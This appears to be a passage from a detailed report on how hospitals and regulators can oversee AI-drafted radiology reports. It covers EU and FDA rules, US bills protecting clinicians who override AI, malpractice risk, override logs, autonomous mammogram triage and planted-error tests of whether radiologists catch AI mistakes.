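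Systems that reach the market before August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a company can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design stays the same. Developers of drafting systems often update their models, so whether their systems stay exempt will largely depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

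The rule could also change before it takes effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament is due to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

### What the FDA asks of decision-support software

In the United States, the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets four conditions that decision-support software must meet to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or similar signals. It must work from medical information such as test results and written reports, and it must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of its advice,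 so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A system that drafts a report from an X-ray fails the first condition, so it is a device however well it explains its output. The guidance describes a similar product that summarises a radiologist's written findings for the report and adds a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for this software if it meets the other conditions and a clinician reviews and finalises the text. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it.

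Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that this example reverses the FDA's 2022 position. Lotter was commenting on a version issued earlier in January, and warned that such software could still make a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch. The change favours the arrangement in which the radiologist finds the abnormalities and the AI writes the impression, though the FDA would not have checked the quality of the writing.

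The guidance also describes what a clinician needs to review the basis of the advice. The software or its labelling should identify the inputs, describe how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and report how well it performed. For each patient, the output should flag unknowns, such as missing or corrupted data. A line stating that the system received no earlier X-ray would be an example.

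The FDA recommends providing all this information for software that developers want to keep outside device regulation. A system that reads the image is a device anyway, so the guidance doesn't entitle its users to the same information. They will depend on what the FDA requires when it reviews each product.

Like Article 14, the guidance mentions automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The second error is the danger with the omitted pneumothorax. The FDA adds that the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. It therefore does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision, which a breathless patient in an emergency department may well need.

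### Laws to protect the person who overrides

Neither of these texts protects a radiologist from an employer. California's legislature tried to do so with a bill, AB 2575. According to an analysis for the legislature, employers would have had to tell staff that they could override a decision-support system when they judged it appropriate for the patient. An employer could not have punished anyone solely for overriding or relying on the system. Workers could have taken complaints to the Labor Commissioner.

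According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, AB 2575 would also have barred one defence that developers can use when a patient sues over a faulty system. The defence is that the clinician should have caught the fault, and that this failure was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the harm. In the invented case, the developer could not have escaped liability by pointing out that the radiologist signed a draft that omitted the pneumothorax. The patient could still have sued the radiologist.

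Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions of clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The objection has some force, because an employer accused of retaliation could reply that the override was bad medicine, and somebody would have to judge that, though a panel of clinicians could have done so. Newsom's message did not discuss the superseding-cause provision.

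Groups representing clinicians disagreed about the bill. A nurses' union co-sponsored it, while the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed it alongside hospitals and health plans.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision-support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. A California radiologist can therefore cite this law when insisting on reading the X-ray independently. However, AB 2575's specific protection against retaliation for disagreeing did not become law.

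A federal bill, the Right to Override Act, has similar aims. According to Congress.wiki, it would protect health workers, including clinicians who are not employees, from adverse employment action for overriding or challenging AI recommendations. Covering non-employees could matter to the many radiologists who work in independent practices under contract to hospitals. BillTrack50 summarises a bill on the same subject that would also require facilities to set up AI committees and train their staff.

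In late November 2026, Utah's AI policy office published draft language for the 2027 legislative session that defines what a clinician's review has to involve. A system that drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis would need a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" before any clinical action, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). For a review to be meaningful, the provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached that patient. A radiologist who signed fifty drafts in a batch without opening the images would presumably fail this test. The office describes the language as "not set in stone".

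### When a recorded override proves wrong

Suppose the invented case is reversed, and the draft does report a small left pneumothorax. The radiologist enlarges the image, decides the line is a skin fold and deletes the sentence. The lung then collapses further and the patient sues.

If a radiologist working without AI had made the same mistake, the patient's lawyer would have had to persuade a jury that a competent reader would have seen a faint line. With AI, the lawyer can also show the jury a time-stamped draft in which the software reported the pneumothorax, and a record of the radiologist deleting that finding.

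Researchers have tested malpractice scenarios on mock juries, and Bernstein and colleagues tested ones in which radiologists disagreed with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that such research suggests disagreeing with AI could make doctors more likely to lose a malpractice suit. One explanation is that people tend to assume the AI is never wrong, even if they are wary of its use in hospitals. Real juries hear expert witnesses for both sides, so the experiments are better evidence of jurors' first impressions of an override than of how often doctors would lose. Even so, radiologists who have heard about the experiments may hesitate to delete a doubtful AI finding.

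The jury sees an unrepresentative case, one in which the software was right and the radiologist overruled it. In the earlier example of a pneumothorax detector, 20 of 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, and the detector flagged 19 of them along with 49 patients without one. Suppose a careful radiologist rejects 47 of the 49 false flags and, by mistake, two of the 19 true ones. Of these 49 rejections, 47 (96%) were right, and only the other two could lead to a lawsuit over a missed pneumothorax. To judge the decision fairly, a jury would need to know that 49 of the detector's 68 flags were false.

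If the radiologist accepted every flag for fear of a lawsuit, the reports for those 49 patients would wrongly say they had a pneumothorax. Some would have further scans or spend a night in hospital unnecessarily. Writing "possible pneumothorax" each time would be legally safer but nearly as unhelpful to the emergency doctor.

Accepting the AI's conclusion also carries legal risk. If a radiologist signs a draft that proves wrong, both the patient and the developer can blame them for failing to override it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues make the general point in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

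The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants others to bear some of that responsibility. Its October framework divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems, Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which set out who pays for a claim. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*.

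Legal protection would ease this dilemma only if lawmakers wrote it carefully. If it covered physicians who followed a faulty AI but not those who overrode a correct one, accepting the AI's draft report would always be the legally safer choice. A rule based on whether the clinician had examined the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion would treat both decisions alike. It would also give clinicians a reason to keep a record of how they reached that conclusion.

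### What a useful record holds

The signed report alone can't provide that evidence. For the original invented case, a fuller record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry in the invented case | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| First impression, with the time | "Right effusion, left pneumothorax", entered before the draft opened | The radiologist found the pneumothorax independently |
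| Material the system received | One chest X-ray, one line of history, no earlier study | "Unchanged" had no basis |
| Software version and original draft | The version number and the full text | Whether the same version makes this mistake for other patients |
| Change made | Deleted "unchanged", added "small left pneumothorax" | The change affected the findings and not just the style |
| Reason | "No earlier study" and "AI omission" | What the radiologist thought was wrong |
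| Later evidence | A CT scan or a second reader's opinion, if there is one | Who was right |

The software can fill in most of the log automatically. The radiologist has to enter the first impression and choose a reason from a short list, or write a few words if none fits. Changes of style don't need a reason. The log should also keep the drafts that radiologists accepted, since a department can't work out an error rate from disputes alone.

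Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI advice, with documentation, before it enters the medical record. Accepting a draft would then leave a record, whereas now only overriding one does. The risk is that clinicians will start confirming drafts without thinking.

### Who settles the disagreement

The radiologist's signed report should stand until there is a reason to change it, because the patient's care can't wait for a committee. If there is urgent doubt about the report, a colleague should look at the image straight away.

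The later review can be slower. Gaube and colleagues give an example from brain CT in which oversight software records diagnoses, a senior radiologist audits the decisions and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. Ideally, the senior radiologist would compare the two conclusions against the image before learning which came from the AI. Otherwise, the review could repeat the bias it is meant to detect. The developer shouldn't adjudicate because it has an interest in the answer, though its engineers may have to explain what data the system received. A hospital with only one radiologist would need to arrange the review with another hospital.

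The reviewer has to decide whether the patient had a pneumothorax and, separately, whether the radiologist's decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. A CT scan taken an hour later may settle the first question, but a small pneumothorax can appear or grow in that time. Even a conclusive scan doesn't show that the line on the earlier X-ray was clear enough to identify.

Some disagreements have no definite answer. Gitau makes this point about bone marrow samples, where experts can reasonably classify the same borderline cell differently and a majority vote hides their uncertainty. An adjudicator should likewise be free to record a disagreement over a faint line on an X-ray as unresolved. Forcing a verdict would make either the radiologist or the software look more clearly wrong than the image justifies.

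### Getting the correction to the people who need it

If nobody else has read the draft, the radiologist corrects it before signing, and the patient's record contains only the right version. If the emergency doctor has already seen it, the radiologist should phone them and then note in the report what changed and when. Without that note, the doctor's earlier decision would look inexplicable. The same applies when a reviewer finds a mistake after the report is signed, except that more people, including the patient, may have acted on it by then.

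The developer needs a different package, with the patient's identity removed, that contains the software version, the list of inputs, the original draft, the correction and the adjudicator's conclusion. Engineers could then see that the system wrote "unchanged" with no earlier study for comparison, and add a rule to prevent it. The omitted pneumothorax is harder to fix, because one example gives them little evidence of why the system overlooked it. The developer should also be careful about training a model on every correction, since some corrections will be wrong.

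Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of oversight, and a correction can pass through all of them. A radiologist who edits one patient's report provides real-time oversight, but the edit alone leaves the fault in the system, where it can affect the next patient. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many reports and redesigning or retraining the system. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, for example by using reports from a hospital to require retraining.

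### Whether to keep these logs

A patient's lawyer may obtain a log of overrides, and an employer may use it to rank radiologists by how often their corrections slow the work down. Radiologists who expect this may override less often, or may make their real decision before they enter anything. The log would then give a false picture of how they use the system.

The bill that BillTrack50 summarises would partly address this by prohibiting the sharing of override data that could identify a particular professional, which would make league tables harder to compile. It might also hinder a patient who wants to know what happened to their own report, so any such rule needs an exception for individual cases.

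A log can also protect the radiologist. In the skin-fold example, the entry "lung markings continue beyond the line, skin fold" would show that the radiologist looked for the right sign and had a reason for the decision. If the software stores its drafts, a hospital that doesn't record reasons still has the most damaging record, a deleted finding with no explanation. The log would also be the best evidence against a developer whose system repeatedly omits the same finding, because without it each omission looks like one radiologist's oversight.

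The case for keeping logs is stronger than the case against, provided that the hospital separates their uses. Anything that affects care belongs in the patient's record. The adjudicators and the people who maintain the system need the details of each disagreement, while managers need only department totals. Before promising staff that a log is confidential, the hospital should find out whether a local court could order its disclosure.

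### When no clinician reads the image

All these arrangements assume that a clinician sees the draft, but one company's software is now allowed to report some mammograms without one. The Berlin company Vara announced on 2 September 2026 that its software had received European certification for "autonomous triage", according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The software can report a mammogram without a radiologist reading it if it classifies the mammogram as clearly normal. At least one radiologist reads every other mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

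The approach is attractive because European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Vara says around 97% turn out normal. The report is also much simpler than a chest X-ray draft, since it contains only one claim. But any missed cancer is an omission, the hardest kind of error to catch from a report.

Vara's safeguard is a monitoring system that sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this provides systemic oversight but not real-time oversight. It could detect that a new scanner has caused the software to clear too many images, but it is less suited to finding a single cancer that the software missed while otherwise working normally.

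Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms would find few cancers for the number of readings required. Suppose the software clears 60,000 mammograms a year and one in 2,000 of them, or 30 in all, shows a cancer that a radiologist would have spotted. A 1% sample would contain 600 mammograms and, on average, 0.3 of those cancers. In about three years out of four, it would contain none. A 10% sample would contain three on average, but would require 6,000 readings. Choosing the mammograms that scored closest to the threshold should find more cancers per reading, but would miss cancers in mammograms that the software scored far from it.

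The law is unsettled on how much human involvement such a system needs. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which is difficult if they never see the mammogram. But if Vara's product is on the market before August 2028, Article 14 won't apply to it until its design changes significantly, or until 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. California's AB 1979 would seem to rule out such a report if only licensed professionals may interpret mammograms. Utah's draft puts systems that diagnose without meaningful review in a separate class.

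The woman herself is then the first person who could contest the report, and she may not know there is anything to contest. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, published by the Michigan Law Review, argues that patients should be told when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis. It does not propose a right to veto the AI or to insist on a human reader. Disclosure alone would therefore let her object, but it would not require anyone to act on her objection.

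For a challenge to change the result, the screening programme would have to let the woman or her doctor request a radiologist's reading. It would also have to keep the image, the software version and the score so that the radiologist could see what the software had cleared. A woman who finds a lump needs a diagnostic examination whatever the screening report concluded, and she shouldn't have to challenge the report to get one. Her doctor also needs to know that no radiologist has looked at the mammogram.

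## Testing whether clinicians catch the system's errors

A log of overrides shows what radiologists changed, but not what they missed. If a radiologist signs the invented draft without noticing the left pneumothorax, the log records an accepted draft, just as it would for a draft with no errors. To find out how often this happens, a hospital needs some way to identify the wrong drafts that doesn't rely on the radiologists who signed them.

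### What the usual measures hide

The share of drafts that radiologists edit is the easiest number to collect. Suppose departments A and B each receive 1,000 drafts. In each department, radiologists correct significant errors in 45 drafts and reword 35 sound ones, so both have an edit rate of 8%. If 50 drafts in department A and 200 in department B contain a significant error, department A signs 5 wrong reports and department B signs 155.

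Edit rates also depend on personal habit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examined how 207 clinicians changed the wording of consultation notes that AI had drafted. Twenty-eight made far larger changes than the rest, probably because they restructured whole drafts, and four changed almost nothing. Those counts don't show who caught more mistakes. A reader's rejection of a report doesn't mean that a machine made an error, either. In a large chest X-ray study that Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed, readers accepted AI reports in 70.5% of their ratings and radiologists' reports in only 73.3%.

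Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well radiologists catch errors, because most drafts are right. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a radiologist who signs every one unread is 95% accurate. A radiologist who corrects 70% of the wrong drafts and changes nothing else is 98.5% accurate. Their scores differ by only 3.5 points, although the first radiologist caught no errors.

Speed and confidence are also poor substitutes for measuring whether clinicians catch errors. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a study in Munich in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools. Three of the radiologists became faster and four became more confident, but none of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, some radiologists were less accurate with certain tools because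 they reported more false positives.

### Three numbers a hospital needs

Two rates describe what radiologists do with the drafts:

correction rate = wrong drafts that the radiologist put right ÷ all wrong drafts

harmful-edit rate = right drafts that the radiologist made wrong ÷ all right drafts

A hospital needs both numbers because a radiologist could raise the correction rate by distrusting everything. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting errors from what they call synergy, which requires people to intervene when the AI is wrong and rely on it when it is right. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the third number is the harm that remains in the signed reports.

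Someone has to grade that harm separately from counting the errors. When Corbière and colleagues built a benchmark for their report-checking software, they inserted errors meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists who did not know this graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. The radiologists also logged more errors in abdominal reports than in chest reports (841 against 741), but fewer significant ones (198 against 262). A department that only counted errors would therefore have focused on abdominal reports instead of chest reports.

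Counting individual errors as well as whole reports also helps. If the radiologist in the invented case deletes "unchanged" but misses the pneumothorax, they have corrected one of two errors, and the report is still wrong because it contains the more urgent one.

### Radiologists who accept more drafts over time

The best-known study of how radiologists adapt to AI drafts, *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (Hong and colleagues, 2025), measured speed and acceptance. Five radiologists interpreted 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. The model KARA-CXR drafted the findings for each X-ray, without an impression or recommendations.

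Radiologists' reading time fell from 25.8 seconds per X-ray at the start to 19.3 at the end, and the share of AI drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% in the first batch to 60.2% in the last, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. If the batches were equal in size, each contained 108 X-rays, and a typical radiologist approved about 59 drafts unedited in the first and 65 in the last.

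Those six extra approvals could be sound drafts that the radiologists would earlier have reworded, or faulty drafts that they would earlier have corrected. The acceptance rate is the same either way. The radiologists may also have sped up because they had learned the software. They approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so they were not approving everything. But the researchers would have needed the correction rate in each batch to tell whether the radiologists became less vigilant. Hong and colleagues caution that growing comfort with unedited drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and call for studies in real clinics.

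Hong's team also compared reading with and without drafts in a separate experiment on 758 chest X-rays. Drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved the average quality of the reports (Health Imaging, *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*). This is good evidence that drafts can help, but the average combines X-rays that had sound drafts with those that had faulty ones.

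### Drafts in live practice

The study at Northwestern Medicine is more realistic because the radiologists were reporting on real patients. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the tool. Average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists without the tool did not speed up over the same period, which makes it more likely that the drafts caused the drop.

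Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They rated clinical accuracy on a four-point scale, and the scores for the two sets did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

These results make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one. If the share of signed reports with a significant error had risen from 5% to 8%, a simple comparison of 400 reports from each period would have detected the rise only about 40% of the time. The reviewers also unanimously agreed on accuracy scores for only 61% of the imaging studies, which makes a small difference harder to see.

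The later corrections are an even weaker check because radiologists can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Maskell, in *The practice of radiology needs to change*, puts the everyday error rate in radiology reports at about 3% to 5%. At that rate, 11,980 reports would contain roughly 360 to 600 errors, but radiologists corrected 16 or 17 of the reports.

The reviewers scored signed reports rather than drafts, so their scores don't give a correction rate. For a typical chest X-ray, the radiologists added, deleted or replaced a number of words equal to 31% of the draft's length, but that figure combines changes of fact with changes of style. They also chose whether to use the template containing the draft, and may have used it more for straightforward X-rays. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not randomised and suggest that having two people read each X-ray would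 allow a more direct comparison.

In a separate part of the study, software searched the draft reports on 97,651 X-rays over 11 weeks for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without alerting any clinicians. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the software had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft ruled out a significant one. A hospital testing its radiologists should include drafts like these eight.

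### Building a test with planted errors

Acosta and colleagues' small pilot counted the errors left in the signed reports, rather than the share of planted errors that readers caught. A hospital can build a larger test from its own old X-rays and its system's mistakes.

*RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing CT reports, shows how to collect realistic errors. A language model compared preliminary reports with the final versions, and a radiologist rejected its false leads and added differences it had missed. A radiologist then graded each difference for severity. A department that compared AI drafts with signed reports in this way would collect only the errors its radiologists had already caught. To find errors they had missed, it would need radiologists who have not seen the drafts to read a random sample of the same X-rays.

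The benchmark left out comparisons with earlier scans because nobody could verify them from a single CT. A test of drafting systems should include these comparisons, along with the earlier scan or a list of what the system received.

The testers then insert the errors into sound drafts. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) used sensible rules for this. Each error must be clinically plausible and change the meaning, no sentence may contain more than one error, and the report must still read naturally after a deletion. An omitted finding must be important enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or care. In the invented case, the testers would have to remove the pneumothorax from both the findings and the summary, or a radiologist could spot the contradiction without looking at the image.

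Most faulty drafts in the test should contain a single error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, only about one in seven AI reports with a faulty sentence had more than one.

The mix of errors can change the result a great deal. When Sossavi and colleagues examined how often second readers rejected an AI's false alarms on mammograms, the readers rejected 63% of those on large benign calcium deposits, 46% of those on tiny ones and 21% of those on benign masses. A hospital should therefore report the correction rate for each type of error and weight the average by how common each type is in practice:

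overall correction rate = Σ (share of errors of type k × correction rate for type k)

Suppose radiologists correct 80% of invented findings and 40% of omissions. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would correct 60% of errors overall. If three quarters of the system's real errors are omissions, they would correct 50% in practice.

Omissions need particular care because even readers who are looking for errors miss them. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a proofreading test by Shen et al. (2026), two residents caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. In another proofreading test, by Yi and colleagues, residents and attendings (fully qualified doctors) caught 80.0% of all the errors planted in 200 reports, and senior radiologists caught 89.3%. Radiologists in routine practice have less reason to expect an error and must check the image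 as well as the text.

To separate the effect of the draft from the difficulty of the X-ray, the testers can prepare three versions of each case and show each version to different radiologists.

| What the radiologist receives with the X-ray | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| No draft | How often radiologists find the pneumothorax unaided |
| A draft that reports the pneumothorax | How often they wrongly remove a correct finding |
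| A draft that omits it | How often they add it |

If 80% of radiologists find the pneumothorax unaided but only 55% add it to the faulty draft, the draft accounts for the 25-point difference. Another 20% would probably have missed it even without the draft, and they may need better training or a second reader rather than a warning about automation bias.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version of this design with 20 radiology residents in Türkiye. Each of 15 written breast cases came with a correct or deliberately wrong estimate of cancer risk. The test had two forms with opposite versions of each case, so no resident saw the same case twice.

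Wrong AI estimates reduced the share of correct management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced residents. An average across both groups would have hidden how vulnerable the early-stage residents were. However, the test had no version without an AI estimate, and early-stage residents classified only 44% of the cancers correctly even when the estimate was right. Some of their mistakes were therefore probably due to inexperience rather than the wrong estimates.

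A hospital can't assume that trained clinicians will catch the system's errors. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with errors planted in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

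The test should also include long and short lists, with errors near both the beginning and the end. If radiologists correct 75% of errors in a quiet hour and 50% on a busy night, a test run only in quiet hours will overstate how many errors they correct. The testers should assign the lists at random, or the best radiologists might all get the short ones.

Radiologists' habits change as they use the system, so the hospital should repeat the test after several months and after each major update. Each round needs new cases, because radiologists may remember an unusual X-ray. If the testers assign cases to rounds at random, a fall in the correction rate is less likely to come from harder cases. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after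 a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

### Realism, consent and patient safety

The testers have to decide what share of the drafts will contain an error. If only 5% do, as in the example above, a test with 100 planted errors requires 2,000 readings. At 160 seconds each, these would take 89 hours, or about four and a half hours for each of 20 radiologists. Planting errors in a fifth of the drafts cuts the total to 22 hours, but it could make the radiologists more alert than usual, as may have happened in the Nottingham study. A hospital could use the higher rate for most of its testing and run a smaller set at the realistic rate to see how much the error rate affects the results.

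The hospital should plant the errors in draft reports on old, anonymised X-rays in a test installation, as for the blank-image tests. Using the drafts of patients who are waiting for a report may seem more realistic, but it would be dangerous, because any error the radiologist missed could affect a patient's treatment before the testers intervened. Old X-rays may still show a real finding that the original radiologist missed, so someone outside the test team should keep the key to the patients' identities and be able to contact their doctors.

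The radiologists should agree to take part and know that some drafts will contain planted errors, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the hospital should treat the result as closer to their best performance than to an ordinary shift. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues obtained informed consent from residents and collected their anonymous answers to fictional cases. That protected patients and residents, but the residents read descriptions of images, so the researchers could not test whether anyone would search an X-ray properly. Each radiologist can see their own result in private, while managers get only the totals, as with the override logs.

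A safer way to study real patients is to collect an independent reading before the report goes out. In a trial described in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. Reports written with AI help scored slightly higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12). A hospital could use the same arrangement to compare the two junior radiologists' reports only for patients whose AI drafts were wrong.

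A hospital can also check reports after radiologists sign them. According to the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, one AI system compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their finished reports, and reviewers confirmed relevant missed findings, including pneumothoraces, in 0.1% of cases. Such a check may catch errors in time to help the patient, but the 0.1% is a minimum because it excludes findings that the AI system also missed.

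### When the answer key contains the AI's mistakes

All of these measures depend on knowing the right answer for each X-ray. The existing signed reports could supply these answers, but many of them began as the AI's drafts and may repeat its errors.

Suppose 100 drafts are wrong and radiologists correct 70 of them. In the other 30, the draft and the signed report contain the same mistake. Anyone who compares the drafts with the signed reports will find only the 70 corrected errors and conclude that the correction rate is 100%. A developer who trains the next model on those signed reports will also teach it the 30 mistakes.

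This problem may affect Northwestern's pneumothorax results mildly. Some radiologists were already using the drafts during those 11 weeks, so a draft that omitted a pneumothorax might have led a radiologist to omit it too. That case would be missing from the 33, and the software's sensitivity would look higher than it was.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much the answer key can affect a result. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI model trained on a public dataset's labels. Scored against those same labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A radiologist and two residents then graded the X-rays independently and judged 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which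 could be due to chance.

The students were not clinicians. The new graders often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so their labels may also contain mistakes. The comparison still shows that an AI model can look more helpful when the answer key comes from its training data.

Radiologists who have not seen the AI's draft should write the hospital's answer key, using a same-day CT scan where one exists. They can leave a case unresolved, as the adjudicators of an override can, and the hospital should calculate its results with and without those cases.

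### Whether radiologists keep their unaided skill

A radiologist who stops searching images independently might gradually become worse at it. The hospital would then lose its main protection against omissions and its backup when the software is down. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of those they performed without AI. The fall is worrying, but the patients may have differed between the two periods.

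*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such loss in a prospective Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI but showed no lasting gain or loss.

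The Norwegian interval is still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, which would affect many patients. The trials also measured different kinds of growth, and the Polish doctors continued to use AI for some patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill loss is therefore possible and worth checking for, but not established. Neither study involved radiologists editing drafts, which might affect their skills differently.

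The cases without a draft in the planted-error test can provide that check. If radiologists find fewer abnormalities in those cases from one round to the next, their unaided skill may be declining. If they still do as well without a draft but add fewer of the findings that drafts omit, they are more likely relying too much on the drafts.

### From a test result to a monthly estimate

Suppose that a hospital produces 10,000 reports a month from AI drafts, that 5% of the drafts contain a significant error, and that radiologists correct 70% of those. The number of wrong reports that they sign is

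10,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.70) = 150

This leaves out errors that the radiologists introduce. If they also introduce errors into 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts, that adds 95 wrong reports to the 150 they failed to correct, for a total of 245. Suppose that radiologists working without drafts would have signed 200 wrong reports. If the hospital counted only uncorrected errors, it would think that the drafts had prevented 50 wrong reports, when they had led to 45 more.

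The 70% correction rate is an estimate. If the hospital plants 100 errors and the radiologists catch 70, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 60% to 78%. With 500 faulty drafts a month, about 110 to 200 reports could therefore go uncorrected.

That range assumes that each planted error is an independent test, but some radiologists are consistently better than others. If each radiologist sees m errors, and ρ measures how alike one radiologist's results are (0 for no more alike than different radiologists' results, 1 for identical), the test is worth only

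effective number of errors = total number of errors ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ten radiologists are each tested on ten errors and ρ = 0.1, the 100 errors provide as much information as about 53 independent ones. The interval for the share of errors caught widens to between 57% and 81%, or about 97 to 217 uncorrected reports a month.

The 5% is uncertain too. If it comes from an independent review that found 20 faulty drafts out of 400, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. Combining this range with the original interval for the correction rate gives roughly 90 to 250 uncorrected reports a month, before allowing for differences between radiologists. Planting more errors would reduce only part of that uncertainty, so the hospital should also have independent radiologists review more drafts.

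Changes over time are even harder to measure. If radiologists catch 70 of 100 errors in January and 60 of 100 in July, the fall could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 70% to 60%, the hospital would need about 350 planted errors in each round. A small hospital could reach that number by sharing a test with others that use the same system.

The hospital also has to find out what kinds of errors remain. If 100 of the 150 remaining errors are missed findings that would change a patient's immediate treatment, such as a pneumothorax, the hospital may need a second reader or a separate detector straight away. If only five are, improving the drafts may be a better use of its money.

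Better drafts might not reduce the number of wrong reports. If the share of faulty drafts fell from 5% to 3% and radiologists still corrected 70% of them, they would sign 90 wrong reports a month instead of 150. But if they trusted the better drafts more and corrected only half of the faulty ones, they would still sign 150.
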